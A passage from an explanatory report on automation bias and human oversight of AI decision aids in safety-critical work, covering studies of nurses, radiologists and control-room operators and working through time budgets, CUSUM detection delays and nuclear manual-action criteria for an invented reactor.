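A simulator trial could separate the explanations better than most existing studies do. Researchers would record whether the operator opened the pressure curve and ask what it showed. Before revealing the score, they would also ask for the operator's own judgement and how confident the operator was in it. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people never check the available evidence, and strong automation bias when they check it and follow the AI anyway. A log of opened screens can't fully distinguish the two, because someone can look at a falling curve without taking it in. The researchers would vary how many other tasks operators have, how much effort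 checking takes, what operators know about the AI's accuracy, and whether the advice appears to come from software or a colleague.

Such a trial would still not measure pressure from the organisation. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour reliably but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk from opioids and similar drugs, can be accused of overprescribing and even lose their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since the person may not trust the system at all. But a control-room operator who expects blame every time they overrule an alert will behave much like one who trusts the AI too much.

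### The study with 462 nurses and students

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how people respond to AI predictions of varying quality, in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. It was unusually large for this field, with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

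Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the displays. Participants always saw the patient's demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment had four conditions:

- these data alone;
- the data with an AI prediction, which gave the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care and appeared as a solid red bar;
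- the data with AI annotations, which marked findings relevant to the patient's condition;
- the data with both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants performed 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading, according to *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the three researchers.

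A performance 120 percent worse sounds impossible, but the percentage is not a share of correct answers. It compares the change in concern that the AI causes with how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, without AI, they rate emergency patients at 7 on average and the others at 3, a gap of 4 points. A correct prediction that raises their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 9.4 moves it by 2.4 points, or 60 percent of the gap. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 3, performance is 100 percent worse, and the emergency patient receives no more concern than an ordinary one. At 120 percent worse, concern falls to 2.2, so the participant worries less about the emergency than people without AI worry about a patient who is fine. (These ratings are invented to show how the measure works.)

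The most misleading predictions did more harm than the best ones did good, but the AI could still help on average. If every prediction produced either a 60 percent gain or a 108 percent loss, the average would turn negative only if more than a third of them were misleading. However, a good average can hide a few cases in which the AI causes a nurse to miss an emergency they would otherwise have noticed. The researchers therefore examine strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately, in a method they call Joint Activity Testing.

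Some of the patients that the AI misjudged were easy to assess without it, yet participants who saw its misleading predictions got these cases wrong. The researchers' later analysis suggests that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was right or wrong, and that neither laziness nor a conscious decision to defer to the AI explains the results. AI assistance seems to have changed how participants thought about the patient. This counts against the view that people simply save effort, though the published accounts do not describe measuring which data participants looked at.

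The annotations made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen. Ohio State University quotes Rayo as saying the red bar "swept everything else away". Shown alone, the annotations influenced concern in the same way as the predictions, but less strongly. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) reports that explanations did not consistently offset the effect of poor AI output.

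Most of the participants were students, so their results may not carry over to experienced staff. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few for a precise estimate of how working nurses respond. The mammography experiment suggests that professionals would resist wrong predictions somewhat better but still follow many of them. No patient was at risk, and participants could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. They had only ten cases to learn when the AI was unreliable, whereas a nurse who used it for months might learn its weaknesses or come to trust it more. The numbers are therefore unlikely to predict the effect well at any particular hospital, but its direction agrees with the results from pilots and radiologists.

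### Raw readings and stated confidence

Operators cannot catch most wrong AI outputs without the raw readings beside them, but showing the readings is not enough. In the nursing study, participants could see the vital signs and laboratory results in every condition, and their performance still fell sharply when the prediction was wrong.

Layout probably affects how much operators rely on a score. An operator can get an answer from a solid red bar at a glance, but has to interpret a table of vital signs. A designer could make the reactor's score smaller than the pressure curve, or show it as a mark on the curve at the readings that raised it. An operator needs only a few seconds to glance at the curve. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the finding that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis. Under that finding, "pressure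 has fallen 6 points in two minutes" is a safer message than "shut down", although the operator needs longer to act on it.

There is also some support for showing operators the aid's confidence in each case. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey as saying that people show more bias without this information. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* also lists displaying uncertainty as a possible remedy, but does not test its effect.

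A risk estimate like the nurses' red bar shows how likely an emergency is, but not how far to trust the estimate. At the reactor, "risk 10 percent" could be based on thousands of similar past cases, or it could apply to a situation that never occurred in training. A separate confidence value might warn the operator of the difference, but only if it is calibrated, and AI systems can report high confidence in wrong answers about unfamiliar data. Reading one more number takes the operator little time. Most of the work falls to the developers, who have to show that errors are more common when confidence is low.

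### Outputs that say "I don't know"

An AI could flag cases it cannot assess and leave the judgement to the operator, which avoids falsely reassuring the operator with a low score. Similarly, the Ohio State researchers' preliminary design principles say that a machine should show people how it is out of step with the world, even when it cannot detect this itself. For instance, a display could show the age of each reading, which does not require the AI to recognise its own errors.

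Neither the nursing study nor the mammography experiment included an AI that could decline to answer, so they cannot show whether people would respond well to one. Such an AI would also have to decline in the right cases, which the language models in the power-grid test often failed to do. An operator who expects the AI to decline when it cannot justify an answer may trust its unjustified answers more.

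Every "I don't know" also leaves the operator to do all the work of making the judgement. If the reactor's AI declined on 1 percent of its readings, the operator would receive 86 such messages a day and would probably start to ignore them. Grouping them into one message for each continuous period of uncertainty would reduce the number, but if there are still too many, the AI is not ready for the task.

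### Explanations

Explanations help when they make a wrong output easy to detect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments with people, explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

Suppose the reactor's AI gives a low risk score and explains that the pressure drop "is consistent with the recent valve adjustment". To check this plausible explanation, the operator has to work out how far the pressure should fall after such an adjustment, which is most of the original problem. An explanation such as "the score uses pressure only, and the pressure reading has not changed for five minutes" takes seconds to check and points to a frozen sensor.

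Many explanations of machine-learning outputs are of the less useful kind. Software often computes them after the prediction, as approximations of what the model did. Sánchez notes that small changes in the input can alter these explanations and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore increase operators' trust without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

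Some specialists are more optimistic about transparency. Slides from NASA argue that higher degrees of automation bring greater benefits when they work and greater problems when they fail, and that transparency can reduce the problems without giving up the benefits because it helps people understand the situation. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, also recommends real-time transparency. These recommendations are compatible with the failure of explanations if transparency means showing the state of the plant and the limits of the AI, but they are much less convincing if it means giving a paragraph of reasons after each score.

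### Judging before seeing the AI output

Designers can also hide the AI output until the operator has recorded a judgement. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. This step is a cognitive forcing function, meaning that it makes people think before they can accept an answer. An operator who has already written "pressure falling, possible pump failure" will at least notice that a low risk score conflicts with that judgement.

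This works better against shortcuts than against deference. In the pathology experiment and in Klingbeil's game, participants formed their own judgement, and some still abandoned it for the AI's. Requiring operators to write down a reason before they change their answer might help, since "the AI said so" would look weak. Jovchevski and colleagues propose similar design tools, "reflection machines" and "defeaters", intended to make users think critically about a recommendation.

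Judging first takes more effort than the other remedies. The operator has to assess the case in full and then compare the two answers, which uses up much of the time the AI saves. An inspector with weeks to review ultrasonic data often has time for this. At the reactor, a minute spent on an independent judgement after an alert takes up a twelfth of the available time, and hiding the alert itself for that minute would make no sense. The display could instead show the alert and the raw readings immediately but hold back the score and the suggested cause until the operator has typed a short assessment.

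Judging first is also poorly suited to errors of omission. The software can prompt operators for a judgement when it raises an alert, but it has no such cue when it misses a failure. The plant could schedule checks in which operators read the pressure curve without the score. With one check an hour, however, a check would fall within the 12-minute time budget for only one in five failures, and some of those checks would leave too little time to respond. More frequent checks would catch more failures but would give operators back more of the monitoring that the AI was supposed to take over.

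### Warnings and training

Reminders to stay alert are easy to add, but operators can easily ignore them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In December 2023, after many more crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who were repeatedly inattentive. In 2024, Kahn and colleagues found it unclear whether the changes worked.

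Training has a mixed record. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In a more recent trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified ones. But the trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Training on the conditions in which a particular system fails, which *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists among the possible remedies, may be more useful than general lessons about AI errors.

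An organisation's rules can also encourage or discourage reliance on automation. During the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. They followed the system's automatic classification of the threat although they had seen that it was unreliable. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's approach with that of the US Navy, whose rules for the Aegis combat system favoured human judgement. They also describe harm caused by bias against the automation in Aegis.

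### When following the AI is right

An operator who always distrusts the AI will make mistakes too. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it performs better than they do, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. At a reactor with frequent false alarms, an operator may dismiss a real one.

Relying on a good AI can improve results. In a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support than with standard screening. Sánchez points out that the AI in such trials directs attention to a specific spot, which the doctor can check quickly.

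In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Many of the doctors would have scored higher on these written cases if they had followed the model more often. The trial did not establish why they didn't, and real patients are less clear-cut than written cases.

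Some simple arithmetic shows why reliance that looks like bias can be sensible. Suppose an operator and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question, with accuracies h and a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is

P(AI right | disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If an AI is right in 95 percent of cases, an operator is right in 85 percent, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in about 77 percent of their disagreements. In 10,000 cases, an operator who always gave way to the AI would correct 1,425 wrong judgements and abandon 425 right ones. Counting only the abandoned right judgements would show automation bias in about 4 percent of cases, even though giving way is the more accurate policy for an operator with no further information. A rate of 6 or 7 percent therefore does not prove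 excessive reliance by itself. The pathology experiment provides better evidence of a problem, because wrong reversals outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29.

But the operator often does have further information. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that following a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot check. They do not treat this as a general excuse, and describe a loan officer who judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy but is not confident in that judgement. The officer knows that the AI's training data contain few such applicants, yet follows its high-risk label because it is usually accurate. The AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to a case that the officer knows is rare in its training data. Similarly, a reactor operator who knows that a technician has just replaced the pressure sensor has good reason to doubt a score based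 on that sensor, however accurate the AI was last year.

Whether to follow the AI also depends on how harmful each of the two errors would be. In the earlier base-rate example, only 8 percent of alerts were real, so a good policy would be to check the raw readings at every alert rather than shut down each time. If there is no time to check and a missed failure would be catastrophic, shutting down can be right even though the alert is probably false.

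Regular reliance on AI may weaken the skill an operator needs to disagree with it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined the bowel for precancerous growths called adenomas. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one or more in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in patients could explain part of the drop.

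Operators cannot easily learn from experience how much to trust an AI. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then examined its results across 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised this because they saw one alert and one patient at a time. A reactor operator, who might see one real pump failure in several years, would have even less evidence. The plant would have to collect alerts and outcomes from many similar pumps and tell operators how often the AI is right and in which conditions it does badly.

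## How much time is left for a decision

Most safeguards against a wrong AI output take time. An operator who opens the pressure curve, waits for more readings or forms an independent judgement acts later than one who follows the alert. Designers can check in advance whether a safeguard fits into the available time by adding up the estimated time for each step.

### The time budget

Seven steps have to fit into the reactor's time budget of 12 minutes (720 seconds). The detection time in the table comes from a formula explained below, and the other durations are hypothetical.

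| Step | What happens | Seconds | Seconds since onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The AI collects enough evidence for an alert | 230 | 230 |
| Computing and display | The alert reaches the screen | 10 | 240 |
| Noticing | The operator sees the alert | 30 | 270 |
| Diagnosing | The operator works out what is wrong | 150 | 420 |
| Deciding | The operator chooses to shut down | 60 | 480 |
| Acting | The operator gives the shutdown command | 60 | 540 |
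| System response | The core's heat falls far enough | 120 | 660 |

The time margin is the time available minus the time the steps require, which here is 720 − 660 = 60 seconds.

Detection is the longest step. The pump is already failing, but the AI doesn't yet have enough evidence to issue an alert, so nobody in the control room knows about the failure. Once the alert appears, the operator may be busy with something else and need 30 seconds to notice it. Working out whether the pump, a valve or the sensor caused the alert takes another 150 seconds. Deciding takes a minute because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and the operator may want to consult a supervisor.

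Acting can also take longer than pressing a button. Guidance from the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2016) breaks the task "Start Pump A" into smaller ones: opening the right display, finding the pump, verifying that it is the right one, checking that it is safe to start, opening its controls, selecting "on", confirming the command and verifying that the pump is running. The last part of the time budget is the reactor's response, which depends on physics, so neither training nor a better display will shorten it.

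The latest decision time is the last moment at which a decision can still prevent the harm. A designer finds it by working backwards from the safety limit: 720 − 120 − 60 = 540 seconds after onset. The alert appears at 240 seconds, so the operator has 300 seconds to notice it, diagnose the fault and decide. The plan allows 240 seconds for this, which leaves the same 60-second margin. An operator who knows only the 12-minute limit could easily overestimate the time left to decide, because the alert appears eight minutes before the limit but only five minutes before the latest decision time.

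Now suppose the operator spends 90 seconds checking the raw readings before deciding. The total rises to 750 seconds, so if the failure is real, a shutdown that would have been in time takes effect 30 seconds too late.

The sum assumes that one person does the tasks one at a time. If a second operator checked the readings while the first diagnosed the fault, the check would add no time to the total. But the second operator may have other work during an emergency. The NRC warns that a high workload can delay a task until it is too late, and that even a crew that finishes on time may have little or no margin for further complications.

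### Why fewer false alarms mean later detection

To give fewer false alarms, a detector has to wait for more evidence, so it detects real failures later. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, shows how much later. For each reading, the software calculates how probable that value would be if the pump were failing and how probable if it were healthy. It takes the logarithm of the ratio and adds it to a running total:

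S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)])

Here x is the newest reading, p₁(x) is its probability (strictly, probability density) if the pump is failing, p₀(x) is its probability if the pump is healthy, and S(n) is the total after n readings. The total never falls below zero. When it reaches a threshold, the software gives an alert.

Suppose a fault lowers the pressure by 1 point, one standard deviation of the readings (their usual scatter), and holds it there while the core heats up. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the logarithm simplifies to d − 0.5, where d is how many standard deviations the reading lies below normal. With a healthy pump, d averages zero, so the total tends to fall and stays near zero. If the pump is failing, d averages 1 and the total rises by an average of 0.5 per reading, which is D, the information per sample.

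The threshold depends on how many false alarms the plant will accept. If G is the mean number of samples between false alarms, a threshold of about ln(G) is enough, and the average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(G)/D samples

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the method to finding when a language model starts to make things up. It explains the formula by noting that each sample supplies D units of evidence on average, and the detector needs ln(G) units before it can stop.

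For one false alarm in 100,000 readings, ln(G) is 11.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives 23 readings, or 230 seconds at one reading every 10 seconds. The next table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates and shows the margin left if the other six steps take 430 seconds.

| Readings between false alarms | Average time between false alarms | Detection delay | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 138 seconds | 152 seconds |
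| 10,000 | 28 hours | 184 seconds | 106 seconds |
| 100,000 | 11.6 days | 230 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 116 days | 276 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 3,150,000 | 1 year | 299 seconds | −9 seconds |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds a delay of 46 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one a year would make the average shutdown at this reactor 9 seconds late, though a plant manager might consider that limit a reasonable target.

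More advanced software cannot avoid this trade-off if it uses the same readings. Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, ln(G)/D is the shortest worst-case average delay any detector can achieve. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits Moustakides with showing in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. If a supplier's AI detects a known fault much sooner than CUSUM, it must be giving more false alarms or using more information.

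More information can shorten the delay considerably. A second pressure sensor with independent errors would double D and halve the delay to 115 seconds. Taking a reading every 5 seconds would also halve the delay if successive errors stayed independent, but that becomes less likely as readings get closer together. A detector that combines many signals may shorten the delay further. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates D at about 3.5 for a signal with 33 features, and at that value the reactor's AI would need only three or four readings.

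The size of the fault matters even more, because D grows with the square of the shift. A shift of two standard deviations gives D = 2 and a delay of 58 seconds. A shift of half a standard deviation gives D = 0.125 and a delay of 921 seconds, so detection comes more than three minutes after the reactor has reached its limit. The steady fall of 3 points a minute in the earlier examples is easier to detect because each reading is further from normal than the last. The same detector would catch it after about 80 seconds.

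### Averages hide late alerts

The 230-second detection delay is an average, and some alerts come much later. If the running total behaves like a random walk with a steady upward drift, the standard deviation of the delay is about 96 seconds, which is more than the time margin. Detection then takes over 290 seconds in roughly one failure in five. In those cases, the margin is used up before the operator sees the alert, so even a perfectly executed plan finishes late.

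The average is also approximate. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper bound with an extra term that the simple formula leaves out. For a shift of one standard deviation, this term adds about four readings and raises the bound to 272 seconds. The true average can be well below the bound, so engineers should simulate the detector with realistic faults instead of relying on the formula. They should also allow for slow detection, for example by planning around the delay that only one failure in 20 exceeds.

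The intervals between false alarms vary widely too. Several works, including *First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection*, measure a detector's false-alarm performance by the mean interval, called the average run length. According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the intervals are approximately exponentially distributed. With a mean of 11.6 days, half of them would be shorter than 8 days and one in ten longer than 27. A month without a false alarm is therefore poor evidence that the detector has improved or stopped working.

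### Making room for a check

The reactor's designers could make time for the 90-second check by accepting more false alarms.

| Detector | Check of raw readings | Total | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm in 100,000 readings | No | 660 seconds | 60 seconds |
| One false alarm in 100,000 readings | Yes | 750 seconds | −30 seconds |
| One false alarm in 1,000 readings | No | 568 seconds | 152 seconds |
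| One false alarm in 1,000 readings | Yes | 658 seconds | 62 seconds |

With the faster detector, the check fits and leaves 2 seconds more than the original plan. But the operator gets almost nine false alarms a day, or more than 3,000 a year, compared with less than one real failure a year. If noticing, diagnosing and checking each alert takes 270 seconds, false alarms take about 40 minutes a day. Operators would probably hurry the check or skip it, but the calculation assumes they do neither.

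The faster detector needs about 14 readings, and nine more arrive during the operator's 90-second check. The total is about 23, as many as the slower detector needs by itself. If the operator only watches the same pressure curve, the faster detector mostly transfers work from the software to a person. The check is much more useful if the operator looks at data the AI does not have, such as the current in the pump's motor.

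An operator who does rely on the pressure curve should judge by the readings taken after the alert. A CUSUM alert appears only after a run of low readings, so the curve will look low even when the alert is false. The average of nine new readings has a scatter of a third of a point. If the operator treats an average more than half a point below normal as a failure, the check will be wrong about 7 percent of the time, for healthy and failing pumps alike.

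### How nuclear practice compares the two times

Nuclear engineers have long made this kind of comparison to decide whether a plant may rely on a person for a safety action. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) alerted reactor owners that more plants had recently come to rely on operator actions in place of automatic ones.

One approach is to set a minimum time in advance. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 began this way because designers and regulators needed a guideline for when an operator, instead of an automatic system, could start a safety action. According to an older NRC document, the criteria included an acknowledgment that there was no adequate database to support them.

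The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements of manual actions. The current edition dates from 2019, and the society reaffirmed it in 2024. The scope of an earlier edition, reproduced in the GlobalSpec catalogue, describes its time intervals as minimum values that the plant's design has to provide before a safety analysis may count on the operator. They are not predictions of how fast operators work. The 1994 criteria allowed more time than operators were expected to need to act correctly, so the intervals already included a margin.

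A plant can also measure how long its own crew takes. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) describes this method for actions outside the control room after a fire, such as closing a valve by hand. Analysts calculate how much time the crew has before damage occurs. A randomly chosen crew then demonstrates the action as realistically as possible, and the analysts compare the crew's time with the time available.

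The guide sets out four points on a timeline:

- T0, when the first sign of the fire appears;
- T1, when the crew has finished its diagnosis;
- T2, when the crew has carried out the action and confirmed its effect;
- T3, when the time available runs out.

T2 plus a time margin must come no later than T3. At the invented reactor, the alert (T0) comes at 240 seconds, the decision (T1) at 480, T2 at 660 and T3 at 720. The steps from the alert onwards take 420 of the 480 seconds available.

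The time left for a decision depends greatly on when the clock starts. The NRC's timeline starts at detection and shows the fire's undetected growth as a separate period before it. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that includes the delay before the first cue as a separate quantity. Even specialists can find a time limit ambiguous. In January 2008 review comments published by the NRC, a reviewer asked whether a draft's 30-minute limit began with the event or with its first indication.

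With AI, this ambiguity could hide the most important delay. A supplier might show in a simulator that operators shut the reactor down within seven minutes of the alert. If the AI takes four minutes to raise that alert, the total is 11 minutes, close to the 12-minute limit. A sound analysis has to include detection and state how long it takes in a slow case. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation of its fire procedures, estimates the response time of smoke detectors in an attachment, and an AI detector needs a similar estimate.

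### Why the margin has to be generous

The time margin is meant to cover the difference between a feasible action and a reliable one. The NRC considers an action feasible if a crew has shown that it can be done in time, even if the crew succeeds in only one attempt out of three. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions.

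Responding to a real event can take longer than a demonstration suggests. Operators may be delayed by a locked door, a stiff valve wheel or a faulty radio. Smoke, noise and water on the floor are hard to reproduce in a demonstration, and a crew often can't operate the real valve while the plant is running. People also differ in strength, memory and response to stress, and they need time to recover from their own slips. Some of this applies less to an operator who gives a command from a control room. But operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and an alert they notice there in 30 seconds could take them several minutes to notice in the middle of an uneventful night.

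The NRC looked for data to quantify the margin and found none that it could use directly. In 2004 it asked six experts to work through imagined fires and estimate how long each step would take. In one case, two operators had to protect a cooling system by disconnecting breakers and closing a valve. The example assumed that this took 24 minutes in a demonstration. The experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. For closing the valve alone, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration, their estimates ranged from 5 to 14 minutes.

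The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC later abandoned the rule it had wanted this figure for, and it says analysts need not always use a factor of 2. The factor comes from a small group's judgement about a few examples, and the NRC notes that such panels can lose minority views or follow a dominant member.

Even as a rough guide, the factor shows how tight the reactor's time budget is. Doubling the 420 seconds needed after the alert gives 840, but only 480 are available. The reactor's physical response does not depend on the operator, but doubling only the 300 seconds of human work still gives a total of 720. That is also more than the 572 seconds the faster detector would provide after the alert. The NRC warns that if only tens of minutes are available and the actions are complex, simply comparing the time needed with the time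 available may not show that the actions are reliable.

Estimates of human response time also have weaknesses. For a South Korean study of fire safety, Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) interviewed plant operators to collect timing information. Operators know details that an outside analyst would miss, but the NRC cites evidence that they can be too optimistic about how quickly they will act. The NRC also reports that when it drafted guidance in 2009 on relying on operators if digital safety systems fail, commenters asked for more help with the uncertainty in both the time available and the time required.

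A margin can also shrink after the plant has approved it. The NRC therefore expects long-term monitoring to show that operators can still complete these actions in time. An AI update that made the reactor's alerts 20 seconds slower would use up a third of the margin, even if it made them more accurate.

### Data age

All these calculations assume that the screen shows the reactor as it is now. Data age is the time since the displayed information was last true of the system or last checked. Even when everything works, a pressure value on the reactor's display can be about 20 seconds old, because readings are 10 seconds apart and the AI takes another 10 seconds to process each one.

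Old values can look current because the rest of the screen keeps changing. Suppose a congested network delivers every reactor pressure reading 90 seconds late. The displayed clock is correct, the screen refreshes every second, and the pressure moves up and down as usual. No reading is missing, and a check for a frozen sensor finds normal variation. The operator has no reason to suspect that the pressure curve is 90 seconds behind.

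The alert appears 330 seconds after the pump begins to fail, instead of 240. This leaves the operator 210 seconds until the latest decision time, but the plan needs 240, so the shutdown takes effect 30 seconds too late. The delay takes as much time as the 90-second check but doesn't benefit the operator.

A timestamp shows that a reading is old only if it records when the sensor took the measurement. The time the reading arrived or the screen last refreshed will look recent however old the measurement is. The clocks in the sensor and the display also have to agree. The Flight Safety Foundation lists delayed data among the hidden risks of AI safety tools and suggests monitoring how fresh the data are, with automatic alerts before anyone uses the AI's outputs.

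Even a correct timestamp does not show when a sensor is sending an old value as a new measurement. The NRC's *Abnormal occurrence reports* describe a case at a US nuclear plant in which the level reading stuck at about half full for a short period while operators were pumping water out of a tank. The water was still going down, and the operators did not notice. A fresh timestamp would have made the false reading look more trustworthy. The plant later changed the measuring system to give separate level indications. For such a sensor, the useful age is the time since someone last confirmed the reading against an independent measurement.

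Other values on the screen may not provide an independent check. The NRC gives the example of a faulty pressure signal that also distorts the displayed margin to boiling, because the software calculates the margin from that pressure. The two readings agree and together may look normal. An AI score that uses the same signal would agree as well. An operator who compared all three could reasonably feel reassured, even though all three depend on the same faulty signal.

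An AI output often combines data of very different ages. The reactor's score might use a temperature from 5 seconds ago, a pressure from 90 seconds ago and a maintenance record from last month. If the display showed only the time of the calculation, all three would look new. The display should show the age of the oldest input that could change the result.

How long a reading stays usable depends on how fast the quantity changes. If the pressure can fall by 3 points a minute and an error of 1 point matters, a reading is out of date after 20 seconds. A record of the pump's model number may stay valid for years. Designers could set an age limit for each input and have the display grey out the score when an essential input exceeds its limit.

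Measurement times also help the operator judge how much time is left. Nobody sees the onset of the fault, so a countdown that starts when the alert appears will be wrong whenever detection was unusually slow or the data arrived late. CUSUM can estimate the onset, because the fault probably began soon after the last reading at which the running total was zero. If the sensor took that reading at 14:03, the display could show 14:12 as the deadline for a decision. The estimate can be wrong by several readings, so a careful designer would show a somewhat earlier deadline.

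## Whether AI support makes decisions faster and better

AI could save time at the invented reactor by raising the alert sooner or helping the operator respond faster. It could also help the operator make a better decision, which may not save any time. Studies often combine these effects into a single claim of better performance, but each needs its own measurement.

| Effect | What to measure | At the reactor |
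|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Time from the onset of the fault to the alert | 240 seconds |
| Quicker response | Time from the alert to the completed command | 300 seconds |
| Better decision | How often the operator takes the right action | Failures caught in time and needless shutdowns avoided |

A trial that measured only the time from fault to command would record 540 seconds at the reactor. If AI cut this to 440 seconds, researchers could not tell from that measurement whether the alert came earlier or the operator responded faster, or whether the shutdown was the right choice.

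### A simulated chemical plant

Some of the most detailed evidence for control rooms comes from a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe its 80 alarms and the procedures for dealing with them. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups of 23:

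- group 1 had paper procedures and alarms without priorities;
- group 2 had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority;
- group 3 had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures;
- group 4 had the same support as group 3, plus AI advice.

The AI checks for inconsistent readings, such as too little flow through a valve in automatic mode. It forecasts the plant's state over the next ten minutes and recommends the action with the best expected result. A second component, trained by trial and error, proposes an exact setting, which the software uses only if it lies within the range that the first component recommends. In one case, the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, and the exact setting was 5.6.

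Each participant faced three faults. In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup while limiting the loss of pressure. In scenario 3, there was a flood of alarms, and a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the temperature safe until the 18th minute.

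*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 87 participants. The table compares groups 3 and 4, which differed only in the AI advice. Reaction time runs until the participant takes manual control. Response time runs until the last adjustment in scenario 1 and until the switch to the backup in scenario 2. Recovery time runs until the low-pressure alarm clears. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. It does not measure the size of the difference.

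| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.15) |
| Response time | No significant difference (p = 0.08) | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | Does not apply |
| Recovery time | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | Shorter with AI (p < 0.001) | Does not apply |
| Accuracy of the setting | No significant difference (p = 0.20) | Better with AI (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |
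| Severity of the outcome | No difference (p = 1) | Better with AI (p = 0.004) | No significant difference (p = 0.28) |
| Share of participants who failed | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No significant difference (p = 0.18) |

The AI clearly helped participants act sooner in the two simpler scenarios. One or two of the 34 comparisons between these groups would probably reach p = 0.05 by chance, but the speed results are far stronger than that. However, all times were measured from the fault, not from the first warning. The AI detected faults early and alerted participants, so the shorter times could come from an earlier warning, a quicker response or both.

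The evidence for better decisions is thinner. In scenario 2, the AI group's outcomes were less severe, but the share of participants who failed did not change. The paper also reports better overall performance with AI in scenarios 1 and 2, but this adds little because performance in those scenarios was graded on recovery time alone. Amazu and colleagues measured accuracy as the squared distance between a participant's setting and the middle of the range in the procedure. They replaced six missing accuracy values with zero, which is a perfect score on that scale.

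### Where the AI brought no gain

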